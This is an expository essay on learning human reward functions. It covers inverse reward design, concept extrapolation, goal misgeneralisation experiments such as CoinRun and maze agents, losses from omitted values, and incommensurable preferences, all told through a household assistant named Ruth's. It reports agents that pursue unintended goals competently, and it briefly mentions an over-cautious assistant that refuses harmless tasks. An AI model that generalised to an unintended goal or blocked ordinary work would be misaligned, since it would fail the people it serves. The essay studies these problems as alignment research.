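The full calculation takes a lot of computing, because Z(w) requires a plan for every possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it by sampling some proxies or by pretending that Alice demonstrated the path herself and applying inverse reinforcement learning. In the second method, β sets the number of imaginary demonstrations, so a more reliable designer counts as having given more of them.

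### Caution about what the statement left out

Uncertainty about lava doesn't help if the robot maximises expected reward, because it then plans with the average weights. Suppose the target in a new yard can be reached in four steps, two of them on lava, or in eight steps on dirt alone. The robot thinks a step on lava is equally likely to be worth 5, 0 or −5, so it plans as if the step were worth 0.

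| Route | Lava worth 5 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth −5 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | 8 | −2 | −12 | −2 | −12 |
| Around it | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that maximised its average reward over the plausible weights would cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample plausible weights and choose the path whose worst-case reward over that sample is highest, so it goes around.

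Worst-case planning depends on where each candidate reward function sets its zero, while planning by expected reward does not. If one option is worth 0 under every candidate, the robot will choose it unless another option beats it under all of them. The designer therefore has to pick a reference point to be worth 0 under every candidate. If that point is the robot's starting position, the robot stays put when it is very unsure. In the researchers' tests, the average features from the original environment worked best. It also helped to take the worst candidate separately at each step, probably because a small sample is more likely to include, for each kind of terrain, some candidate that gives it a low reward than to include a single candidate that gives them all low rewards.

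The main experiment used grid worlds with a simulated designer. The original worlds were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the new ones were 5 percent lava. The cautious robot avoided lava better than one that took the proxy literally, even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 raw sensor readings for each square. Both robots did worse when the designer based the reward on the output of a classifier trained to recognise only dirt, grass and targets. The classifier had no category for lava and sometimes labelled it as a target.

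The cautious robot also avoids good things that nobody mentioned. If the red squares were gold dust worth 5 a step, it would still go around and lose 16. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that the robot will need to ask the designer more questions. The problem would be serious in Ruth's house, because she has mentioned so little. An assistant that treats everything she hasn't mentioned as potentially harmful won't ruin the varnish, but it might also refuse to touch her new saucepan.

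The method also can't find the true reward function if the prior gives it no probability. It considers only reward functions that are weighted sums, and its error model leaves out systematic mistakes by the designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps the assumption about proxies but allows any space of true reward functions for which the learner has a prior and can approximate the update.

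### When concepts come apart

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested a robot with two sensors that always agreed about the terrain in the original yard. In the new yard, one sensor reports lava as target and the other reports it as grass. The difficulty is that "target" used to pick out one kind of square and now picks out two. Alice's proxy may rely on the first sensor, but a proxy that relied on the second would have led to the same behaviour in the original yard. The cautious robot therefore heads for a square that both sensors report as target.

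Stuart Armstrong uses the term *model splintering* for cases where a concept's usual features stop occurring together. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, illustrate it with the definition of death. Before the twentieth century, doctors could define death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart went together with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it. A police machine using the old definition would arrest heart surgeons for killing their patients. Franklin and colleagues argue that every human concept outside mathematics is a bundle of correlated features, so any of them can splinter. They call it *value splintering* when this happens to a concept that someone has used to state a value.

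Suppose Ruth has always said that she likes home-cooked dinners. Until now, a home-cooked dinner was one that somebody in her family had made in her own kitchen. The assistant can now make dinner there without her family's help. Neither her statement nor the dinners she has praised settle whether that dinner counts as home-cooked.

Some changes do less damage to a concept. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, Armstrong points out that a car painted a new colour is obviously still a car. The concept of temperature, by contrast, has split into at least two concepts, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of being hot or cold.

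His main example uses photographs of faces. Every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it, every other face has "sad", and a machine earns reward for images labelled as happy. As long as face and word agree, the machine doesn't need to distinguish them. Once it can change the words, it produces a gloomy face with "happy" written underneath. The original labels fit a reward for smiles and a reward for text equally well. A designer who wanted a machine that reads captions could have used the same photographs, though we tend to assume that the designer wanted smiles.

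### What training picks by default

A learner trained in the ordinary way will usually follow one of the possible continuations without signalling that there was another. If it stays competent but pursues a goal its designer didn't intend, researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general lemma that training may cause this whenever the training environment is ambiguous between two goals. One of its examples is a machine trained to judge whether code is correct. The designer wants its labels to stay accurate when the faults are too subtle for the human evaluator, but the training examples may not distinguish that goal from another.

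The standard test is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. In their paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 such levels and then moved the coin. The agent reached it in 59.13 percent of 50,000 new levels, while a program that only moved and jumped to the right reached it in 55.50 percent. In one level the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin behind it.

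Behaviour in unfamiliar environments can be consistent even when nobody chose it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They trained most of the agents again with another object. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, covering 276 pairs with 100 mazes each. For each agent, they gave every object a score and predicted the agent's choices from these scores, using the same formula as the total-reward model of human preferences. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73 percent of held-out pairs.

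Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour. A goal from the first round of training also persisted after the second, even if it no longer earned any reward. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and the new feature less, so reversing the order of training could change its final preferences. If something similar holds for household assistants, what Ruth's assistant does about the varnish could depend on whether she taught it about rugs or tiles first. These were small networks in mazes, though. Brown and Young also found that a simple model could predict much of the behaviour from the training sequence, so a designer might be able to foresee some of these effects.

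Language models show related faults. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language model agent in grid worlds that resemble houses A and B. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached its goal every time. The key was useless in versions without the door, but it still systematically influenced the agent's behavior.

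Learned reward functions also become less accurate outside their training data. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports an experiment in which a reward model judged 72.3 percent of comparisons correctly when they resembled its training data. Its accuracy fell to 70.29 percent when researchers translated the requests into other languages, and to 65.69 percent when they randomly replaced some words in the answers. These changes are mild, since translating a request raises no new question about what people value.

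One remedy is to include unfamiliar situations in the training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner of a maze. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1 percent of mazes and is worth at most 1, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score can therefore produce such a mouse. In the experiment, standard training went wrong until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 percent of mazes. In a second task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, it was enough for the cheese to be off the dish in about 1 percent of mazes.

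The researchers then used methods that look for mazes where the mouse has high regret and train it more on those. In the corner task, all these methods succeeded when only 1 percent of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. The most advanced method succeeded in all three tasks at every share of such mazes they tried above zero, down to 1 in 100,000, but those results relied on calculating exactly how well the mouse could have done. When the method had to estimate this, it did worse than standard training in a task with keys and chests.

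Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this training would make the mouse nearly optimal for any mixture of the mazes. They assume that the reward is reliable in the unusual mazes, but concede that in practice a reward function may be wrong in exactly these cases. The assistant can train on a simulated varnished floor before it meets a real one, but somebody still has to say what Ruth would want there.

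### Producing the candidates, then asking

Franklin and colleagues' remedy for splintering is *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept to a new environment while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. For a reward function, it has three steps:

1. The learner detects that features which used to go together have come apart.
2. It produces a candidate reward function for each way of continuing.
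3. It asks the person which one is right, or chooses actions that do reasonably well under all of them.

When the assistant first makes dinner alone, it could ask Ruth whether she cares about the kitchen or the cook. If it can't ask, it could chop the vegetables and leave the cooking to her sister, which satisfies both readings.

Here the candidates come from what the learner encounters, whereas in the classical setup the designer supplies them in advance. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong explains this with pictures of one digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. Any curve of either digit could distinguish the two kinds of picture, so there are hundreds of possible candidates. If the learner then sees pictures of a zero above a one, the candidates worth considering are "top digit" and "bottom digit". Pictures that mixed the left half of one digit with the right half of another would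 suggest different candidates. The learner needs to see some of these new pictures, but they don't need labels.

Aligned AI, a company that develops such methods, turned the example of the faces into a test called HappyFaces, which it presents in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. In the labelled photographs, face and word always agree. In the unlabelled ones, they disagree in a share of cases called the mix rate. The program must produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words. A program that uses only the word for both tasks gets 100 percent on words and 50 percent on expressions. Its average is 75 percent, so only an average above that shows that a program has separated the two.

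The company compared its method with the one in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), which learns several ways of reading the labels and then uses a few more labels to choose between them. That method tends to work best at a mix rate of about 50 percent, where the word gives no clue to the expression. The best result in the comparison was 92.5 percent, at a mix rate of 10 percent.

Once a program has both classifiers, it needs only one answer about a smiling face marked "sad" to choose between them. From that answer, it can work out what the task was and how to label every other picture. A commenter on the post objected that the test is really about sorting unlabelled pictures into groups, and that preparing for every possible split might require more than two classifiers. The company replied that it meant the test as a toy model of monitoring a system already in use.

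*Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, by Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, describes another use of the company's method. The researchers trained a classifier on pictures of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark days, and it learned to judge brightness. The method then found a second classifier. The two pictures on which the classifiers disagreed most were enough to show a person that the second had learned to recognise tanks. The researchers report no accuracy figures and left the details of the method for a later paper.

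In CoinRun, after the usual training, an agent explored 50 levels in which the coin had moved, without receiving any reward there. The method then produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. An agent that maximised the average of the two reached the coin in 65.42 percent of new levels. When a person looked at one picture for each candidate and chose the coin, the agent reached it in 71.70 percent. Averaging helped here because the agent could try to achieve both goals, whereas in Alice's yard it hid the danger.

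Armstrong and colleagues conclude that extending a goal to new situations is a solvable problem. One game with two obvious candidate goals is weak support for that, especially since the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels and the method is proprietary. The result does show that a single human choice can help a lot if the learner first works out what to ask.

### When the person has no answer either

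In all these tests, somebody already knew the answer. The researchers knew they wanted the coin and the tanks. But Ruth may never have needed to decide whether the kitchen or the cook mattered in a home-cooked dinner, so asking her might create a preference, as it could with her savings. More questions help when a situation is unfamiliar only to the machine, but they may only create more such preferences when it is also unfamiliar to Ruth.

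Her judgement may also be unreliable in situations she has never considered. She has learned from experience which dinners she enjoys and which purchases she regrets, but she has no experience with, for example, a machine that imitates her late father's voice. She might find it comforting at first and wish a year later that she had never agreed to it.

Giving Ruth the experience in a simulation may not solve this. A learner with unlimited computing power could observe her in every environment by simulating each one and giving her false memories of how she got there. But a Ruth with forty years of different memories might have different values, and it isn't clear why her choices should bind the Ruth who lives in the house today. Starting every simulation from the present Ruth, with her real memories intact, avoids some of this problem, but her conclusions might still depend on the order in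 which she hears the arguments.

A proposed reply is to learn in two stages. In the first, the learner finds out only how Ruth wants to live while she works out her values. She may want time to think, people to talk to and help with difficult philosophical questions, without a machine pushing her towards any conclusion. In the second, the learner identifies which future lives meet these conditions and learns her reward function only from those. This develops an idea Christiano attributed to Russell, that a machine should learn how people want to deliberate.

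The reply also relies on an error model, which treats everything Ruth does as possibly mistaken except what she says about how she wants her life to go. That seems more plausible than assuming she is right about voices and varnish, but she could be wrong about what she wants for her life too. She might insist that no machine ever try to change her mind, when she would have been better off hearing its arguments. She might even agree, and say she wants to be left alone only because she can't tell helpful arguments from manipulative ones.

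If Ruth's statements about deliberation are only slightly wrong, the result might still be close to what she would have wanted. But if her conclusions depend heavily on the order in which she hears the arguments, there may be no single result she would have wanted. Hopefully, this is rare for people whom nobody is trying to steer, and most of what Ruth now considers important would still matter to her whatever the order.

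In the AXRP interview, Armstrong describes people as having pieces of values, defined across the real and imagined environments they know, which often contradict one another when anyone tries to extend them. He doesn't think there is a true essence of human values to be found, and he concludes that theory guarantees neither success nor failure. His example of success is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which the men who wrote that sentence did not intend. A learner could extend Ruth's values by relying heavily on her feedback, or by starting from either her particular preferences or her views about what her preferences should be. Armstrong says nobody yet knows which of these works best, and he thinks answering that will take experiments more than theory.

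## Why one reward function for all of a person's values is hard to obtain

An assistant that only cooks and tidies needs a reward function only for those tasks. Some researchers have hoped for a *complete reward function*, one that expresses all of a person's values in every environment. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the attempt to learn one. A machine that skilfully maximised such a function could make Ruth's life go better than she could by herself.

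A learner could fail to find one reward function for all of Ruth's values because no such function exists, or because one exists but nobody can obtain it from what she declares. Better questions will bring the learner closer to the function if it exists, but a learner that produces one when none exists has added preferences that Ruth never had.

It is easy to show that a single reward function for all of a person's values exists in a weak sense. A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* proposed ranking every sequence of actions a machine could take, then finding a utility function for which the best sequence is optimal. Such a function exists as long as the ranking does. Another commenter objected that the ranking would depend on difficult judgement calls, with no clear standard for recognising a mistake.

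The proposal also proves very little, because a function that gives 1 to the best sequence and 0 to all others would satisfy it. That function contains no information about how Ruth ranks second-best plans or gambles, and nobody could write it down without already knowing the best sequence. A learner needs a function that ranks all histories, and gambles between them, as Ruth would.

### The number of questions

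Suppose Ruth's life has ten domains, such as health, money and friendship, and each can go badly, tolerably or well. An *additive* reward function assigns a number to each level of each domain, 30 in all, and adds up the ten that apply to her. Setting the bad level of each domain to 0 leaves 20 numbers to find, and using one of those as the unit leaves 19.

If every possible interaction between the domains is allowed, each combination of levels needs its own number. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, and fixing a zero and a unit leaves 59,047 numbers to find. If Ruth supplied ten exact numbers a day, she would need two days for the additive function and just over 16 years for the unrestricted one.

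*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) reaches a related conclusion by studying how much people and machines must communicate before they approximately agree. It derives a lower bound implying that nobody can guarantee efficient alignment across all tasks, and recommends choosing carefully which tasks to align. Both arguments concern obtaining the function, which could exist even if Ruth never had time to report its 59,047 numbers.

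The usual reply is that values have structure. For example, domains might interact only in pairs, as health and money did when illness was much worse for Ruth without savings. The 45 pairs would each need four extra numbers, bringing the total to 19 + 180 = 199, which Ruth could supply in 20 days.

But the learner needs some reason to believe that larger interactions don't matter. It could test for interactions with pairs of gambles like the earlier ones about health and savings. To establish that the function is additive, it would have to rule out 59,047 − 19 = 59,028 independent interactions with these tests, which saves no time. Testing a sample is quicker but less conclusive. If 3 percent of the interactions mattered, 100 randomly chosen tests would miss all of them about one time in twenty. That 3 percent would be nearly 1,800 interactions, which might include the combined effect of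 Ruth being ill, poor and alone.

A better reason to expect structure is that Ruth's brain has limits. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that many utility functions are too hard to compute to be plausible accounts of what people want. Someone could in principle prefer road networks in which the shortest tour of all the towns is under a certain length, but to tell which of two networks she preferred, she would have to solve a notoriously difficult problem. Ruth can give an opinion on most combinations of health, money and friendship within seconds, so she presumably works it out from something much shorter than a table of 59,047 numbers.

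A compact description of Ruth's values need not be a sum over domains. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from concepts such as health, beauty and helpfulness, which can take several steps to apply. To judge whether an action was helpful, Ruth has to estimate what the other person was trying to do and decide whether the action contributed to it. A short rule like this can produce interactions between domains throughout the table. The limits of her brain are therefore a reason to look for a compact description, but they don't determine which one is right.

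A learner can also ask fewer questions if it starts from what most people want, because it then only has to find out where Ruth differs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, may already approximate the meaning of many concepts people use to evaluate things. The learner can test whether it can rely on this starting point by predicting Ruth's answers before she gives them. If its predictions are usually right, it can ask fewer questions about ordinary dinners, but their accuracy is weaker evidence about matters it has never asked her about.

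### What an omission costs

A designer who can't find all the numbers might leave out some of Ruth's values. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that perfect reward specification is routinely impossible and compares the problem to writing a contract. People often leave contracts incomplete, partly because some terms would cost too much to enforce and partly because they expect a third party with better information to fill the gaps later. A machine that maximises an incomplete reward function has no such third party unless somebody provides one.

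In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) calculate how much a person can lose when a reward function omits some of what she cares about. In their model, she cares about several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better for her. Resources are limited, so beyond some point increasing one attribute requires reducing another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value, or floor. A robot receives a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and increases it as far as the resources allow.

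If the robot settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy must be at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower one that wasn't a little further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

Suppose Ruth cares about how tidy her house is, t, and how quiet it is, q, and her utility is

U = −2^(−t) − 2^(−q)

Each extra unit of tidiness or quiet is worth half as much as the one before. Once resources are fully used, the assistant can gain a unit of tidiness only by giving up a unit of quiet, so t + q can't exceed 0. The designer mentions only tidiness. The assistant starts in a quiet, untidy house and keeps tidying:

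| Tidiness | Quiet | Ruth's utility |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (start) | 2 | −4.25 |
| 0 | 0 | −2.00 |
| 1 | −1 | −2.50 |
| 2 | −2 | −4.25 |
| 5 | −5 | −32.03 |

Ruth benefits at first, but the assistant doesn't stop when the benefit runs out. Her final result depends on how noisy the house can become. If quiet can't fall below −1, she finishes with −2.50 and is better off than at the start. If it can fall to −5, she finishes with −32.03.

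Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, whichever attributes the designer leaves out, the loss can be arbitrarily large if two conditions hold. The floor of an omitted attribute must be low enough, and for any given level of utility, the possible states at least that good must form a compact set. Roughly, the second condition means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Ruth's utility meets the second condition because the value of extra tidiness shrinks while the harm from extra noise grows. If her utility were simply t + q, each unit of tidiness would make up for the unit of quiet lost, and the assistant could tidy forever without making her worse off.

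A system that recommends content illustrates the result. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. If the proxy includes only two of these, whichever two they are, optimising it eventually makes total utility lower than it was at the start.

Omitting a value is worse than giving it the wrong weight. Even a poor estimate of how much Ruth values quiet keeps the assistant from sacrificing all of it. If the designer includes quiet but gives it a tenth of its proper weight, the assistant stops at a tidiness of about 1.7, which gives Ruth −3.5. This is well short of the best she could have, but better than the start.

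A reward function for a single task can leave out most of Ruth's values without harm. Her reward for cooking doesn't mention her friendships, but the assistant has little effect on those while it cooks, and it stops at bedtime. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a robot leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, a suitable proxy rises only when the person's utility rises too. A reward function meant to cover all her values doesn't have this protection, because a machine would use it everywhere, including where it has the power to trade almost anything in Ruth's life for something else. Leaving one domain out of that function could do more harm than leaving nine out of the function for cooking.

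The theorem assumes that the attributes compete for the same resources and that the robot never stops optimising. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) accordingly lists it among works that discuss limiting optimisation power to reduce the risk. The theorem also assumes that Ruth has a full utility function, and shows what can go wrong when a designer obtains only part of it.

### What a reward function can express

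The example of the chopping boards showed that some wishes don't fit a Markov reward function, which depends only on the current state and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each definition, they prove that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward function expresses. One such task is for a robot on a grid to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction it chooses, when the state records only its position.

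To see how common such tasks are, they drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of these sets had no suitable reward function. The proportion that had one fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Random sets of policies aren't much like human wishes, though, so we can infer little about Ruth from these proportions. For any task of these kinds in a finite environment, an efficient algorithm can find a suitable reward function or show that none exists.

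For a complete reward function, their result about several environments matters more. A task may have a suitable reward function in each environment separately, but no single function that works in all of them. Suppose Ruth gives the assistant the same instructions for her own kitchen and for her sister's:

- Heating soup and making risotto are equally good plans, provided that the assistant grates cheese over the risotto if it succeeds.
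- Making toast and making risotto without cheese are equally good plans, and both are worse than the other two.

Leaving out the cheese matters only if the risotto succeeds, so it lowers the expected reward by 0.8 times the value of the cheese in Ruth's kitchen and by 0.6 times that value in her sister's. By Ruth's instructions, this loss must equal the difference in reward between soup and toast, which is the same in both kitchens under a single reward function. Both losses can equal that difference only if the cheese is worth nothing, but then soup would be no better than toast. A reward function can fit her instructions for either kitchen alone.

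Abel and colleagues conclude that a designer must know precisely which environment the agent will be in. But in this example, the conflict arises because Ruth ranked plans instead of results. If her values for soup, toast and cheese were settled, the quality of the hob would affect which plans she considered equally good. Bowling and colleagues avoid the problem by starting from preferences between histories. They trace Abel and colleagues' counterexamples to two causes. Some tasks depend on what the agent would do in a state it never reaches, which makes no difference to any history. Others, like the chopping boards, violate temporal γ-indifference, the extra condition that a Markov reward requires.

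A reward function over whole histories needs only von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, so the theorem limits the format of the reward and doesn't show that Ruth's values lack a reward function. But rewarding whole histories gives the designer much more to learn. Abel and colleagues note that the number of histories grows so quickly with their length that history-based rewards may not be reasonable to learn.

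Later work has looked for the boundary between the two formats. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) finds that even when preferences about the future don't depend on the past, a plain sum of rewards may be too simple to represent them. The agent may need a multiplier that changes how much later rewards count, unless the preferences meet an additional condition called additivity. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) derives conditions under which a Markov reward can express the three classes of task in its title. Abel and colleagues had given only counterexamples.

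Some wishes violate the four conditions themselves, so even whole histories don't help. Bowling and colleagues show that this can happen when someone wants to maximise one quantity while keeping the average of another within a limit. Suppose Ruth wants the best dinners she can get for an average of at most £10:

| Dinner | Value | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lobster | 10 | £14 |
| Chicken | 4 | £10 |
| Beans | 2 | £6 |

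She prefers chicken to lobster, because lobster exceeds the limit. But she prefers a coin toss between lobster and beans, which averages 6 in value and £10 in cost, to a coin toss between chicken and beans, which averages 3 in value. Adding the same chance of beans to both options has reversed her preference, which violates the third condition.

The designer can often restate such a wish. If Ruth means that her actual spending must not exceed £300 in a month, the history includes that spending, so the reward function can penalise any month that goes over. The difficulty remains only if she cares about the average across possibilities, including dinners she might have had but didn't.

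Histories have a different limitation when they contain only what the learner does and observes, since Ruth also cares about things it can't see. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of caring about his dogs while they are out of sight in another room. He proposes defining utility over the learner's model of the world and averaging over the hidden states that fit the history:

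u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h) · u(h, z)

Suppose clean pans are worth 1 and dirty ones 0. If the assistant's observations make it 90 percent probable that the pans in a closed cupboard are clean, the history is worth 0.9. This value is again a function of the history, but it will be a poor guide to what Ruth wants if the learner's model is wrong.

### Wanting to want something else

A person can want to smoke and also wish they didn't want to. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) argues that utility functions deal badly with such conflicts because they treat a preference as only a choice between options, with no internal structure.

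A function over histories can represent the conflict if the histories include what Ruth wants at each moment. It could assign 1 to a cigarette on an evening when she craves one and 5 to an evening without a craving. Those numbers are hard to obtain, because her shopping shows only that she buys cigarettes. Sotala describes a task in which children point at one of two trays and receive the treats from the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with more treats, although they understand the rule. A learner that assumed their choices matched their preferences would conclude that they preferred fewer treats.

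Other wishes concern how a situation came about. Ruth might be content in a smaller house if she chose to move there, but resent the same house if her family had manipulated her into moving. She may also care more about whether her life is improving than about how good it is. These wishes rule out a reward function that depends only on the present situation, but they are compatible with one that depends on the whole history.

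If the assistant earns 5 whenever Ruth has no craving, it has a reason to drug her tea, like the learner whose reward measured smiles. The designer then has to include in the reward function her views about which ways of changing her are acceptable, and these may be harder to elicit than her views about cigarettes.

A person can also give different answers to the same question when it is worded differently. Someone with strong religious beliefs might say no when asked whether she wants to doubt them and yes when asked whether she wants to learn the truth, though both would involve reading the same sceptical book. A reward function has to assign one value to the history in which she reads it, so it can't fit both answers. As with Ruth's two lottery tickets, the learner needs an error model to tell which answer, if either, is a mistake.

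Not every such conflict should be treated as an error. Suppose Ruth knows that a roller-coaster is safe and enjoys it because it feels dangerous. The feeling is inaccurate, but an assistant that corrected it would spoil her enjoyment of the ride.

Changes in Ruth's values over time are harder to handle. A reward function for her whole life could reward work when she is 30 and gardening when she is 70. But if she wants to spend her savings on travel at 30 and will wish at 70 that she had kept them, the function has to specify how much each opinion counts. Her statements at each age express one side of the disagreement. Sotala adds that a utility function doesn't model how values change, so the learner can't use it to predict what her values might become.

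Sotala makes a similar point about new circumstances with an example from American law. Landowners once owned the air above their land to an indefinite height, so a long flight would have trespassed on many people's property. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change seemed acceptable because it did landowners little harm and made air travel possible. A record of what landowners preferred before aeroplanes existed, without their reasons, would not have supported that judgement.

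Ruth's values may still be coherent enough for a reward function to be useful. If she might reach several different conclusions after reflection, several functions may represent her equally well. A learner can still act confidently where these functions agree, as they probably do about most dinners. But it is wrong to say that exactly one function is correct on the questions where they differ.

### Options that cannot be ranked

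A reward function compares everything on one scale. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin denied that fundamental values such as liberty, equality and mercy can be compared this way. *The Specification Trap* (2025) concludes that if he was right, no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. The philosopher Ruth Chang has questioned whether comparisons make sense without a respect in which to compare. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) quotes her remark that "A stick can't be greater than a billiard ball", since it has to be greater in some respect, such as length or mass.

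Differences between values don't by themselves prevent a person from ranking options. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, notes that apples and oranges differ in kind, but a shopper can still prefer one basket of fruit to another. Wang therefore calls two options *incommensurable* for a person if she prefers neither and they are not equally good for her. His main example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother.

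Suppose Ruth has a similar choice between a job abroad and staying near her own mother, and prefers neither. The *small improvement test* can show whether the two are equally good. Someone adds £500 a year to the salary. Ruth prefers the better-paid job to the original one, but still has no preference between the better-paid job and staying. If u were a utility function for these attitudes, it would have to satisfy

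- u(job) = u(stay), because she prefers neither;
- u(job + £500) = u(stay), for the same reason;
- u(job + £500) > u(job), because she prefers more pay.

No three numbers can do this, because her attitudes violate completeness, the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, the economist Robert Aumann criticised this condition in 1962 for demanding too much of people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments published in 2019 and 2023 as evidence that people's preferences are incomplete.

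The opposing view is that Ruth's choice reveals a ranking, because she must either go or stay, and an economist can record whichever she does as her preference. Wang replies that this method assumes completeness, so it can't provide evidence for completeness. If Ruth stays, her choice looks the same whether she prefers staying, is indifferent, or can't rank the options but has to do something.

The same problem affects the data that developers use to train language models. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) observes that researchers generally require people to choose between two answers and don't let them call the answers incomparable. It argues that this requirement can make a fully rational person look only partly rational.

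Suppose that over many similar decisions Ruth takes the better-paid job over the original one 95 percent of the time, but when she chooses between staying and either job, she picks each option half the time. The error model based on total reward can't reproduce this pattern. If the learner has equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting reward function puts staying halfway between the two jobs. It predicts that she will choose the better-paid job over staying 66 percent of the time, and the original job over staying 34 percent of the time. The learner therefore infers a preference she doesn't have and treats her even choices as noise. A designer who looked for this pattern could detect it, so forced choices need not hide incommensurability completely.

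Some philosophers, whom Wang describes as a minority, hold that hard choices are hard only because we don't know which option is better. On their view, Ruth has a ranking but can't tell what it is. The small improvement test doesn't refute them, because if she is very unsure how the job compares with staying, an extra £500 is too little to settle which is better. Wang answers that the choice would remain hard even if Ruth knew exactly how each life would turn out. That seems right, but she could still be unsure how much she values each life. So incommensurability is a serious reason to doubt that a complete reward function exists, but it doesn't prove that none does.

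If Ruth has a hidden ranking, an assistant should help her discover it. If she has none, she may form one by deliberating, and an assistant that works out the answer in advance makes the decision for her. This hardly matters for small choices. Wang thinks it is fine to pick arbitrarily between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but often inappropriate to do so in a choice like the one Sartre's student faced.

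*The Specification Trap* argues that a system facing such conflicts must apply a hidden weighting, break ties arbitrarily or consult a person about each decision, which would take too much of people's time. Consulting Ruth only about incommensurable options would take much less time, but the assistant would have to recognise those options. A complete reward function can't help it do that, because for any two options the function either ranks one higher or rates them as equal.

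## Alternatives to a single complete reward function

If Ruth has no ranking of all possible lives, or has one she can't report, the assistant needs something else to act on. A designer could build a utility function from the fragments of preference she does have, and admit that the result is partly invented. Other proposals use goals for single tasks, uncertainty that never quite goes away, or standards set for the assistant's job, instead of one function that covers her whole life.

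### Building a utility function from fragments

Stuart Armstrong published a plan of the first kind in 2019 and explains it in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a podcast interview. The plan starts from *partial preferences*, which are judgements that one thing is better than another within a small mental model. Someone going to the cinema may prefer to bring a friend. Her mental model contains only the film, herself and the friend, so nobody can infer from it what she would want in general.

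Armstrong looks inside people's mental models because he and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal what a person wants. He treats the judgements in those models as the person's preferences, and acknowledges that this is a normative assumption. Under this assumption, a declaration is evidence of what Ruth was modelling when she made it. If she lies, her real preference is the one in her model, not the one she stated.

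Suppose the assistant has to choose between cake and fruit for Ruth's dessert. The method would go roughly as follows, with numbers made up for the example:

1. **Collect.** The assistant asks short hypothetical questions. Ruth would enjoy cake more than fruit, with a strength of 3. She also wants to lose weight, which favours fruit with a strength of 2.
2. **Sort by level.** Both of these preferences are about the world. She also says that her long-term plans should count for more than her cravings. This is a *meta-preference*, a preference about her other preferences.
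3. **Extend.** The learner groups similar preferences and stretches each group to cover situations she wasn't asked about. Her answer about cake becomes a general liking for sweet things. It also puts the groups on a common scale.
4. **Adjust the weights.** The meta-preference doubles the strength of her wish to lose weight, from 2 to 4.
5. **Combine.** Cake now scores 3 − 4 = −1 compared with fruit, so the assistant serves fruit.

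Without the meta-preference, cake would have won 3 to 2. It would also have won if a weak meta-preference had raised the 2 only to 2.5, so a higher-level preference doesn't automatically override a lower-level one.

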